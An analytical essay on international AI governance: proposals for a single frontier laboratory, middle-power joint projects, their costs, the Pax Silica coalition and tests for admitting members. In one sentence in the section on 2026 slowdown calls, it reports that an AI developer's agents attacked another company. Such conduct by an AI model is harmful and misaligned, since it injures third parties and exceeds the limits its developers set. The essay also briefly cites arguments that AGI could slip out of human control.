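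A gradual route would let the partners test those checks first. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) says a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies would have significant advantages over national projects or large technology firms acting alone. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow as the results justified more investment, and only then absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. MAGIC would start with the ban, so its members would give up their own laboratories before knowing whether the shared one worked.

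Both plans work only if governments can see and control the computing that frontier AI needs. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the nuclear goods under export control has six to 59. He says his plan would be much less appealing if developers learned to train good models with far less computing or on scattered machines. The experiments with distributed training suggest that this is a real possibility.

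### Sharing ownership instead of the laboratory

Bostrom would leave AGI development to companies and let people and governments worldwide buy their shares. He calls this "open global investment" and presents it as an improved version of the present situation. It could work with several competing companies or with a single company that governments favour, and he doesn't say which is better. The host government, probably that of the United States, would set safety rules and promise not to nationalise the companies or tax them punitively.

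He first argues that a company's owners can be more widely spread than a nation's citizens. The United States has 4.2% of the world's population, so a US national project would exclude the other 95.8%. On the Gini index, which runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one person has everything), he puts such a project at 0.96 and world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and both distributions are extremely unequal. Taxes on profits would spread the gains more widely, though most of the tax would go to the host country.

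Foreigners could own most of a company without being able to choose its directors. Bostrom imagines three classes of stock, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and suggests that everyone might be able to buy the first while founders and citizens of cooperating countries held the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company issued 900,000 shares of the first class, 90,000 of the second and 10,000 of the third. The first class would receive 90% of the profits and have 7.6% of the votes, while the third would receive 1% of the profits and have 85% of the votes.

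Shareholders with enough votes could replace the board, change the company's mission and press it to give up profits for safety. They couldn't overrule the host government, which could block a model, delay its release or forbid its sale abroad. A Japanese pension fund might therefore own shares in the company even though no Japanese company could use its AI. Governments that invested could still regulate the AI at home and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory.

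Bostrom thinks investors' rights would be harder to break than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the American constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, including property owned by foreigners. This helps protect investors' money, but it is less help to a country that wants a say in what AGI does, since compensation would arrive after it had lost that say. Bostrom also acknowledges that the United States has frozen foreign assets in national security crises. Chinese investors would expect a freeze in the very crisis that shared ownership is meant to prevent, so the shares would probably do little to slow a Chinese project.

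The computer scientist Wei Dai objected on moral grounds that Bostrom's model would legitimise enormous rewards for founders and investors who had increased the danger from AI. He had turned down an invitation to invest early in Anthropic because he feared adding to that danger. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under existing rules, and that governments could still raise taxes on very large gains.

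### The calls to slow down in 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

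When the head of a leading laboratory asks his competitors to coordinate, he supports the claim that racing makes it harder to be cautious. But he also has commercial reasons to want rivals to slow down, so his request is not conclusive evidence. His proposal is much less drastic than a monopoly, because the companies would remain separate and could still check one another. However, the two chief executives made firm promises only about evaluators, who can report that development is too fast but can't slow it. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied the industry didn't need a general slowdown. If one large company refuses to slow down, the others may be reluctant to do so.

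Competing laboratories can pause for a short time. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked another company. Supporters of a monopoly have in mind pauses of several months, which would be a much harder test.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans, according to NDTV. MAGIC's staff would find it harder to give such warnings, because under their contracts they could be imprisoned for disclosing secrets and would be barred from similar work elsewhere. A monopoly would need a protected way for staff to warn the member governments.

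Governments could also order a slowdown without merging the laboratories. In one note, Forethought proposes that when AI crosses agreed thresholds, the United States should halt frontier development for a month and call other countries together to draft treaties. In another, it proposes restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially automated AI research, and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Forethought is unsure whether the halt could be enforced or whether developers could cleanly separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones. If they could, governments would be able to slow an intelligence explosion while several laboratories kept competing in everything else.

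## Could countries other than the United States and China build a shared frontier laboratory?

The United States could refuse to join an international project, or join and later take it over. Some governments and researchers therefore want "middle powers" such as Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea to build a laboratory without the United States. Middle powers are countries other than the United States and China with substantial wealth, research or industry.

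In a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney urged the middle powers to work together so that stronger states could not coerce them. *Capability club*, published by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, applies his argument to AI. In 2024 the United States and China released a total of 73 leading AI models, while all other countries released 13.

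The Paris Peace Forum blueprint describes the middle powers' problem as a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on foreign models, the supplier's government can read their data, raise the price or cut them off, but if they don't, their companies and armed forces may fall behind those that do. The danger of a cut-off became much more concrete in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to suspend two models (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

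### Three plans

The blueprint has 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its lead drafter works at the University of Oxford. A second plan, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), uses the European aircraft maker as its model. ECFR's "capability club" is the loosest of the three.

| | Paris Peace Forum | Tan and colleagues | ECFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Not named; mid-sized economies with AI talent and computing power | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and others | The EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea |
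| Funding | Members give money, compute, data or staff, and get access in return | Existing public compute, purchase commitments, state shareholdings, later sales | Public and private money; members pay to use one another's data centres |
| Legal form | Left open; a few core sites with independent managers | A public-private company, with one national body per country | Linked national programmes |
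| Technical strategy | Shared basic training, and bets on new methods and reliability | Start with existing open models, then train new ones together | Alternatives to today's methods, such as AI for robots |
| Release | Founders decide; the drafters assume licences | One shared online service; each country owns its adapted versions | Undecided, apart from exports to poorer countries |

The economic case for pooling is that training is a fixed cost. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the blueprint's argument, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Ten countries can share the cost of writing one book, and each can print as many copies as it needs. Each country would also run the model on its own machines, so it would keep control over sensitive uses.

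The blueprint's claim about talent is weaker. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in them now. That includes people who left Canada or France years ago for well-paid jobs in California. Citations are also a poor measure of who can run a training job on 100,000 chips. The figure shows how many people a shared laboratory could try to recruit, but most of them would need a strong reason to move.

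Tan and colleagues would start much smaller. They think ten people could build a first product in three months with 100,000 hours of chip time, costing about $150,000. On Nvidia H100s, that much time would allow roughly 1.4 × 10²³ calculations, less than a hundredth of outside estimates for training GPT-4. They propose to begin by adapting an existing open model and seeing whether anyone wants to use it, for which this would be enough. They also want a plan for shutting the company down if it fails, a sensible precaution that governments often leave out of industrial projects.

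ECFR wants the middle powers to look for cheaper routes to advanced AI, because some leading experts expect today's methods to reach their limits soon. But it accepts that new methods would still need a lot of compute. If a new method worked, an American laboratory with more chips could probably copy it and scale it up faster. A coalition could keep its advantage only if the method were hard to copy or relied on something only its members had, such as data from their factories.

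### What Airbus did, and how long it took

In the late 1960s several European companies were building aircraft separately, and none could compete with Boeing. France and Germany founded Airbus in 1970, and Spain and Britain joined later. France handled the cockpit electronics and final assembly, Germany the fuselage, Britain the wings and Spain the tail. Governments lent much of the money for new aircraft, recovered it from sales, and promised orders in advance.

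Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) describes it as the world's largest aerospace manufacturer. Airbus had time to catch up because aircraft designs stay useful for decades. Its first model, the A300, entered service in 1974 and stayed in production until 2007.

A shared AI laboratory would have less time to become competitive than Airbus had. The A300 could sell poorly for several years and still be a competitive aircraft, but an AI model that old is nearly worthless at the frontier. If a coalition took four years to build a laboratory, as Airbus took to get the A300 into service, and the leading AI cluster kept doubling in performance every nine months, a laboratory designed to match today's leaders would open with about a fortieth of the computing power it needed.

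AI also differs from aircraft in its customers. Airlines were few and often state-owned, so a government could more or less guarantee that its national carrier would buy the aircraft. AI has hundreds of millions of users, who can easily switch. ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while the French company Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% even in France. Tan and colleagues conclude that governments will have to rely mainly on supplying compute, talent and models.

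Brookings is more hopeful about demand. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion worth a year, and binding commitments to buy the coalition's AI could help its companies borrow money, as launch orders did for Airbus. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different products. A ministry can commit to buying a secure system to run its power grid, but it can't make citizens use a chatbot that is worse than the alternatives.

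A new AI laboratory can start from a free model whose weights anyone may use. This is one advantage over Airbus, since the plans of the Boeing 707 were not public in 1965. Starting from such a model would save the coalition time but would not give it a lead, because its competitors can use the same model.

Airbus also shows a drawback of dividing work by nationality. Giving each country a part of the aircraft to build kept governments committed, but it meant that factories were located for political reasons. Tan and colleagues propose having no permanent national quotas and starting with perhaps four laboratories. Some governments may then ask why they should pay for jobs in other countries.

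A joint project can easily drift without a product and someone responsible for it. Brookings gives the example of Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that had a standards association and many pilot projects but little capital. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Of the three plans, only *Airbus for AI* calls for a company with a product to sell, so the capability club looks most likely to repeat Gaia-X's mistakes.

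### What exists so far

Switzerland has one of the best publicly funded models, Apertus, which two universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers, a common estimate of the calculations needed for training, is 6.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of outside estimates for GPT-4. Apertus is a serious research achievement, but it was well behind the frontier when it was released. Its developers focused on supporting many languages and using data responsibly.

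The network that published *Airbus for AI* also offers the Apertus model to the public, using computing time that partners in several countries donate. This is an example of countries sharing AI infrastructure, but the partners only host a finished model and can stop donating at any time. *AI Multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, cites a recent cross-border prototype as evidence that countries can own such infrastructure together. It outlines a 36-month path for a small coalition, with pilots in areas such as green energy trade and monitoring biological threats.

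Project Tapestry is a more ambitious attempt to train models jointly. It belongs to the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, which brought about 30 researchers and partners to Paris in May 2026 to plan it. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), the work would go in a cycle:

- Every participant receives the same base model.
- Each trains its copy further on its own data, which never leaves its computers.
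- Participants send back the changes in the weights, and reviewers decide which to accept.
- The project combines the accepted changes into a new base model and sends it out again.

Participants can keep their own adapted versions whatever happens to the project. Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, calls this "anti-capture", meaning that a partner that changes its strategy can't take the technology away from the others. But someone still has to pay for the next base model, and a member without much compute would soon have an outdated model.

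The review process could also be difficult because the planners want to be able to undo one participant's changes, for example if its data turned out to be harmful. Once others have trained on top of those changes, subtracting the changes won't restore the model that would have existed without them. The project would probably have to return to an earlier version and repeat the work.

Tapestry reached its first technical milestone on 1 September 2026, when four sites in three countries trained shared models by exchanging weights, according to the AI Alliance. The test is evidence that the software works across borders, but it was far from a frontier training run. Partners in Vietnam and India have since expanded their work with the project, which expects its first national and industry models in 2027. In Paris, its organisers named compute and funding as two of four obstacles.

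IBM plays a leading part in Tapestry, and the Paris participants included people from Nvidia, an American national laboratory and the team behind the Chinese GLM models, so it isn't an alliance of middle-power governments. This range of participants brings expertise, but it could cause trouble if the US government restricted cooperation with China on AI training.

Companies have been combining too. In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere and the German developer Aleph Alpha announced a strategic partnership. Schwarz Group, a German retail company and large Aleph Alpha shareholder, promised $600 million in future financing (Goldman 2026, *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*). That is 2% of what Anthropic raised in its February 2026 funding round. Goldman noted that Cohere had struggled to keep pace with the American leaders. The partnership may give Cohere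 better access to German customers, but $600 million won't pay for a frontier model.

National programmes have produced more models than joint ones. According to South Korea's science ministry, which used Epoch AI's list, the country released eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is building models for robots and industry. Noetra plans to build a cluster of about 27,500 advanced Nvidia chips and to have a model for robots around 2030.

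### What would it cost to compete?

The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, not counting staff. It projects that the hardware for the leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. These figures extend past growth rates, a method the blueprint warns is unreliable.

The blueprint's cluster figures already look far too low. At the price per megawatt of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, a site with Colossus 2's September 2026 capacity would cost about $36 billion. If computing equipment made up 70% of this, as in the Carnegie model, the equipment would cost $25 billion, more than the blueprint allows for 2028.

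A coalition would also have to aim for the frontier as it will be when its laboratory opens. If the cost of a leading site keeps growing 1.9-fold a year, the rate the drafters use, it will reach about $130 billion in September 2028. Adding 1,000 staff for four years, at $3.3 million per person per year, brings the total to about $143 billion. This is a rough minimum for one site and a small team, with no allowance for delays or the next generation of chips.

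In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a much higher estimate of $500 billion over four years. He says his numbers could be off by a lot but should be of the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to win over voters, industry and host regions | $80 billion |
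| Staff, including compensation for shares they would give up | $65 billion |
| Rented chips and existing public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying about half of the middle powers' AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI systems to help with programming | $3 billion |

Leicht's estimate for the largest item is fairly plausible. Three million chips in Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets would draw about 5.8 gigawatts, close to Leicht's figure. That capacity would cost about $220 billion at Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt. Leicht's cost estimate is around 30% higher because he expects inexperienced buyers to pay more in a crowded market.

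Some smaller items are less consistent. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but their salaries, which he puts at $5–8 million a year, add up to less than $5 billion. He budgets $3 billion for electricity, but running all the chips for a year would use about 51 terawatt-hours, which would cost $3.6 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour. These errors barely affect the total, since compute makes up more than half of it.

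The money promised so far is well below either estimate. Even if the EU raises the full €30 billion (about $35 billion) for its gigafactories, that is a quarter of the minimum and 7% of Leicht's budget. Tan and colleagues cite more than $18 billion in public commitments to AI infrastructure across the G7 countries in 2024 and 2025, some of which came from the United States.

Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Leicht's project would spend $125 billion a year, 18% of that. He argues it could manage with less because it wouldn't have to serve billions of users while it was catching up. The sum is only about half a percent of the combined annual economic output of the EU, Canada and Australia, the founding members he considers most likely.

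Governments could therefore afford the project, but they would find it hard to agree on it. New common EU borrowing would probably face legal challenges, and every member state must approve changes to the EU's revenue. The EU must also start repaying its pandemic borrowing in 2028. Leicht himself thinks that cabinets will not approve $500 billion for a technical bet they still regard as highly speculative.

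Distributed training could ease some of the practical problems. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) suggests it as a way around Europe's shortage of power at any one site, its scattered chips and the difficulty of agreeing on a location. But the paper also names a lack of capital as a chief cause of Europe's gap, and linking small data centres doesn't provide the money for a large one.

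### The parts that would still come from America

Nearly all the laboratory's chips would be American, and Leicht expects the United States to consider blocking their sale once it takes the project seriously. He suggests that the coalition respond by threatening to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia needs these supplies, so he hopes it would lobby Washington to leave the project alone. He calls this a highly risky bet, because the coalition would be using its best bargaining power just to keep buying chips.

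Brookings advises against such threats, because they could start the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers keeping stockpiles, buying from several suppliers and using software that can move between them. These measures work well for a short interruption, but a frontier laboratory would need newly designed chips every year, which it couldn't stockpile in advance.

The laboratory would also need American AI to help build its own. AI agents already write and run much of the code at the leading developers. Leicht reports that Anthropic limits the use of its most advanced models for building competing ones. A new laboratory would have to use weaker agents until it could train good ones, while its rivals improved faster. If AI takes over more of the research, this disadvantage will grow.

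Leicht nevertheless thinks the project could release a frontier model about two years after its launch. A new data centre in Britain or Germany would take longer than that by Carnegie's estimates, so the project would have to rent chips in the meantime. Leicht says Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one large cluster. At that price, his $25 billion would cover a similar cluster for 20 months, but the project would first have to find a company willing to rent one to a new competitor.

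### How much is it worth to be first?

Leicht argues that a country needs its own frontier model if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and the United States can't be trusted to share them. In that case, he thinks a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind, would not help. The best models might be secret, so it would have nothing to copy, and having the second-best model would not protect anyone. If the United States does share its models, he thinks countries would do better to import them and spend their money on using them well.

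He doubts that governments will fund the full attempt, so in practice he favours managed dependence. Countries would sign access agreements, attract American investment and make themselves useful enough that the United States had reasons not to cut them off. This assumes that being close to the leader's technology is worth more than owning weaker technology. It also assumes that Washington will respond to economic incentives, which he has doubts about.

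His argument leaves out cases in which the United States cuts off access for only a few weeks, or withholds only models that are good at hacking. A hospital or tax office could then keep working with a six-month-old model, even if that model was no use against a state-backed cyberattack. A fast follower is a poor substitute for a frontier laboratory, but it costs far less and is quite good insurance against losing access.

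Brookings suggests that the coalition concentrate on critical and regulated uses, such as hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about whether it is the best. On this view, being first matters little because the advantage comes from reliability, private operating data and a legal system that the customer trusts. But China already installs over half of the world's new industrial robots, so the coalition couldn't compete on price. It would also lose its market if foreign frontier models became so much better that regulators stopped insisting on local control.

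Brookings also estimates that this strategy would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that the most plausible European and national funding instruments can provide only tens of billions. The strategy is therefore not a cheap alternative to Leicht's project, although governments could buy it in smaller pieces, each of some use on its own.

A third position is that open models a few months behind the frontier are enough. Tan and colleagues hold a version of this view for the early years, because the world already has plenty of good open models that few people use. Relying on open models would be the best choice if AI spreads through the economy slowly and companies or the Chinese government keep allowing their release. The Paris Peace Forum blueprint accepts that open models may suit many commercial uses, but it expects security agencies to stop the release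 of the most dangerous ones. It also opposes making defence planning depend on a foreign licence.

The blueprint's drafters also disagree with Leicht about partial success. They think even a laboratory that only came near the frontier would bring members talent, infrastructure and influence over international rules. Ben Harack, one of the drafters, said in Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project* that members would benefit even if AI proved only minimally transformative, because they would have invested more effectively in their own AI industries.

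Whether an attempt is worth its cost depends heavily on the value of a near miss. In an invented example, a $500 billion attempt has a 20% chance of reaching the frontier. If a near miss is worthless, as Leicht believes, success must be worth at least $2.5 trillion to justify the cost. If a near miss is worth 30% as much as success, the expected value is 44% of the value of success (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), and success needs to be worth only about $1.1 trillion. People who agree about the cost and the odds can therefore still disagree about whether to try.

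For most governments, the cheaper steps look better for now. Keeping good open models running on local machines and buying secure systems for essential services would help in most of these futures, but wouldn't give governments independence if frontier AI became decisive and the United States kept it for itself. Governments that want to keep the option of a shared laboratory can't wait long, because the cost of a leading site almost doubles every year at the blueprint's growth rate. Leicht adds that American laboratories are dividing their secrets among staff, so researchers hired later may bring less useful knowledge.

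## Who would be admitted, what would they owe, and how could they leave?

Leicht advises most middle powers to depend on the United States on the best terms they can get. The main agreement on offer is Pax Silica, the supply coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025. Its members don't share models, but it is the best available evidence of which countries Washington would accept as close partners in AI and what it would ask of them.

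### Pax Silica from 2025 to 2026

According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch: the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* lists Taiwan, Canada, the European Union and the OECD as guests. Some accounts, including the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, also name the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as founders, probably because both took part in the first summit, but neither had signed at that point.

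Qatar and the UAE had become the eighth and ninth signatories by late January 2026 (Hudson Institute, 2026). India, Finland and Sweden followed. Ten more countries signed around a second summit in Washington in June (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). They included the Netherlands, and the European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June. Published member counts differ slightly. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries after the June summit, plus the EU and Taiwan. Italy signed on 31 July, which would make 25 countries, or 26 signatories with the EU.

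The June summit also produced the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries signed. Signing it doesn't make a country a member of Pax Silica. MLex summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, but in the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories only "express our desire" to pursue such an approach.

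On 15 November 2026, the original seven members, India, Qatar and the UAE signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories agreed to protect much more than chips, including "sensitive technologies" such as software, materials and knowledge, and "critical infrastructure" such as ports, energy systems and digital platforms. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that they also agreed to coordinate against economic coercion and set up working groups. The text does not name China, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman criticised "exclusive groupings" the next day.

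Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission belong to Pax Silica but were not among the ten who signed in San Francisco. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, expected all four to sign within days, according to an Anadolu news agency report carried by Mesazhi (*SHBA-ja dhe 9 vende nënshkruajnë marrëveshjen për sigurinë e zinxhirëve të furnizimit*). They had probably not signed by the following week, when an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard still put the number of signatories at ten (*Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*). European procedure may explain much of the delay. EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate only on 11 November, and it was unclear whether they would authorise it to sign in time (Key4biz's *Pax Silica, l’UE frena l'ampliamento del patto voluto dagli USA*).

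The Europeans also had concerns about the draft's vague definitions, regulatory autonomy and the term "superintelligence", according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Some governments wanted objective criteria for "sensitive technologies", because Washington could otherwise restrict almost anything and ask its allies to follow. The signed definition covers technologies that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. It would not reassure those governments much, because it does not specify who decides when an advantage is meaningful.

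### What is binding?

Neither the original declaration nor the San Francisco text is a treaty. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission has confirmed the original declaration is a political statement without legal force. The San Francisco signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no joint export rules towards China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

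The signatories agreed to help enforce one another's existing rules. The United States will probably gain most from this help because it has the most far-reaching controls on AI chips. On the day of the signing, the US Commerce Department also released a legally binding rule, written by the United States alone, to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

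The five proposed working groups cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply chain hubs, and AI security. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that officials discussed what the groups could deliver over the next six months. Until the groups deliver something, members have little to gain by complying or to lose by leaving.

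Membership isn't exclusive either. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and the 37-member World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026. Within days of signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical cooperation with China on AI.

### Partnership or dependence

Helberg argues for the coalition on the grounds that no country has the whole supply chain. One may design chips, another make the machines that produce them, and a third run the port that ships them. If the members protect all these places together, each gets a more reliable supply. He also told European journalists that membership would let Europe earn money at every level of the chain (Adnkronos, *Pax Silica, Helberg attacca i regolamenti Ue*). The Dutch government similarly hopes membership will help the country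 keep its leading role in the chip industry (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026).

Critics see the bargain as one-sided. French officials have called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to the Euronews report that Tao cites. Mediapart's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* argues that joining puts the EU on Washington's technological periphery. It quotes Benjamin Bürbaumer, a political scientist in Bordeaux, who thinks the United States wants to secure everything from raw materials to customers who can pay.

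The declarations can't create this dependence, because they oblige nobody to buy anything. Europe already depended on American chips and models. The more reasonable worry is that they give Washington another way to apply pressure. Helberg said the EU didn't need to change its AI Act to join, but in the same briefing he attacked the law and held up India's agreement to promote innovation as a model. The EU fears that the innovation working group could become a way to press for changes to European rules. Joining also didn't protect the Dutch from American export policy. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reports continuing tension over the MATCH Act, a US measure on chip technology.

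Under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, groups of American companies propose packages to sell abroad that include chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The US government helps the chosen groups with finance and diplomacy. A foreign buyer gets a working AI system without having to assemble one, but it doesn't get a vote on what the suppliers build next.

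It is unclear whether members of Pax Silica get better treatment under this programme. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that Commerce Department guidance issued in March didn't explain how the programme and Pax Silica would interact. The US government could answer much of the criticism by promising members something definite, such as a minimum number of chips or advance notice of new restrictions. Members could then judge whether the benefit was worth the loss of freedom.

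### Four tests for admission

Pax Silica has no published entry test. Bean reports criticism that its membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but he defends it as the best-placed grouping of its kind. A coalition that shared models would need a clearer entry rule. Whether it admitted the UAE, India or Taiwan would depend heavily on that rule.

| | UAE | India | Taiwan |
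|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic government | No | Yes, with some dispute | Yes |
| Place in the chip supply chain | Little, though it has sites and capital | Modest, in design and assembly | Essential |
| Security standards | Possible at approved sites | Possible at approved sites | Possible, with a high risk of Chinese spying |
| Promise not to spread dangerous capability | Could sign, but has ties to China | Could sign, but has a mixed nuclear record | Could promise, but has trouble joining treaties |
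| US Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Middle tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
| Pax Silica | Member | Member | Guest at launch; status now unclear |

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes democratic government the test for admission. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, develop powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries that supported its strategy. Eventually, even its adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete.

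This creates two kinds of partner. The UAE could receive the benefits of AI but would not share control of it. Amodei doesn't say how to decide which countries count as democracies. India holds competitive elections, but the American organisation Freedom House downgraded it to "partly free" in 2021. A member could also become authoritarian after joining, so the others would need to review its status regularly and be willing to offend a partner whose chips or money they wanted.

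The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the idea in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), arguing that nobody knows how to control AGI, so a democracy that wins the race to build it may still lose control of it. If he is right, admitting only democracies reduces the danger that rulers will misuse AI, but not the danger from the AI itself.

*A place in the chip supply chain* is easier to check and gives the coalition leverage. It would admit Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea immediately, while the UAE would have to argue that electricity and capital count too. But a country can be useful without being trustworthy, and this test alone would make China one of the first countries admitted. China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard.

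Taiwan has a different problem, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Bits&Chips presumes that Taiwan wasn't an official member at the launch because China claims the island. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". An AI agreement could do the same by opening membership to economies as well as states.

*Security standards* can apply to a company or a building as well as a country. The Biden administration combined the two approaches in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted the world into three tiers:

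- The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Taiwan. Buyers there could import advanced chips with few restrictions.
- The middle tier was most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore and the UAE. Each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027 under its basic quota. Companies that met American security standards could get much more.
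- The bottom tier was China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could get almost none.

The first two buildings of Stargate UAE would have exceeded the basic quota about five times over. Approved cloud companies could have built them, but only within further limits. An approved American company had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

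The rule put ten EU members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. Key4biz reports that Brussels feared the split could harm the single market, and that the episode still makes European governments wary. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Pax Silica as a complete reversal because it offers trusted partners the full range of American AI technology, so far without requiring licenses.

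Five of the ten countries that signed in San Francisco (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had been in the middle tier less than two years earlier. Canada, which had been in the top tier, hasn't joined Pax Silica. A government planning a data centre that will take two years to build can't rely on a ranking that changes this fast.

A promise not to spread dangerous capability is central to *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a specialist in AI law. *Chips for Peace* proposes that members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The United States and its allies could enforce the last of these by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing.

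O'Keefe's test concerns what governments do, so a monarchy could pass it and a careless democracy could fail. But promises are hard to verify, as the history of Atoms for Peace shows. O'Keefe and Amodei both take inspiration from this programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953 and through which the United States helped other countries use nuclear energy for civilian purposes. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but in 1974 it tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from the reactor. India called the test peaceful, and no agreed definition clearly ruled that out.

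A promise about AI would need much more precise wording than Pax Silica has used so far. A Trump order of September 2026 made "super intelligence" the American government's term for ordinary artificial intelligence. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) points out that if every system is called superintelligent, the word can no longer mark the point at which systems need closer checks. The agreement would have to name specific abilities, such as designing a pathogen or automating AI research, and the tests that would detect them.

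The test for admission should depend on the kind of membership. A supply coalition mainly needs useful members, and can tolerate an authoritarian country as long as that country gets no model weights. A country that hosts weights should also meet security standards and accept limits on transferring them to others. Whether a country is democratic matters most for members with authority over development, because they help decide whose instructions the AI follows. On that basis, the UAE could host approved sites but not vote on training, India could do both if its sites met the standards, and Taiwan should have a seat under whatever name it can use.

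### What happened to outsiders in four earlier programmes

Governments share technology through CERN, the F-35 fighter programme, the European satellite navigation system Galileo and the uranium company Urenco. The first three have each excluded a former participant from some or all of the work, and Urenco has kept its technology from a country that hosts one of its plants.

| Programme and country | Who decided | What the country kept | What it lost or never received |
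|---|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russia | CERN's council of member states | Published results and its scientists' knowledge | Its institutes' place in the experiments |
| Urenco and the United States | The British, Dutch and German governments | A plant on its territory and the fuel it makes | The know-how to build the centrifuges |
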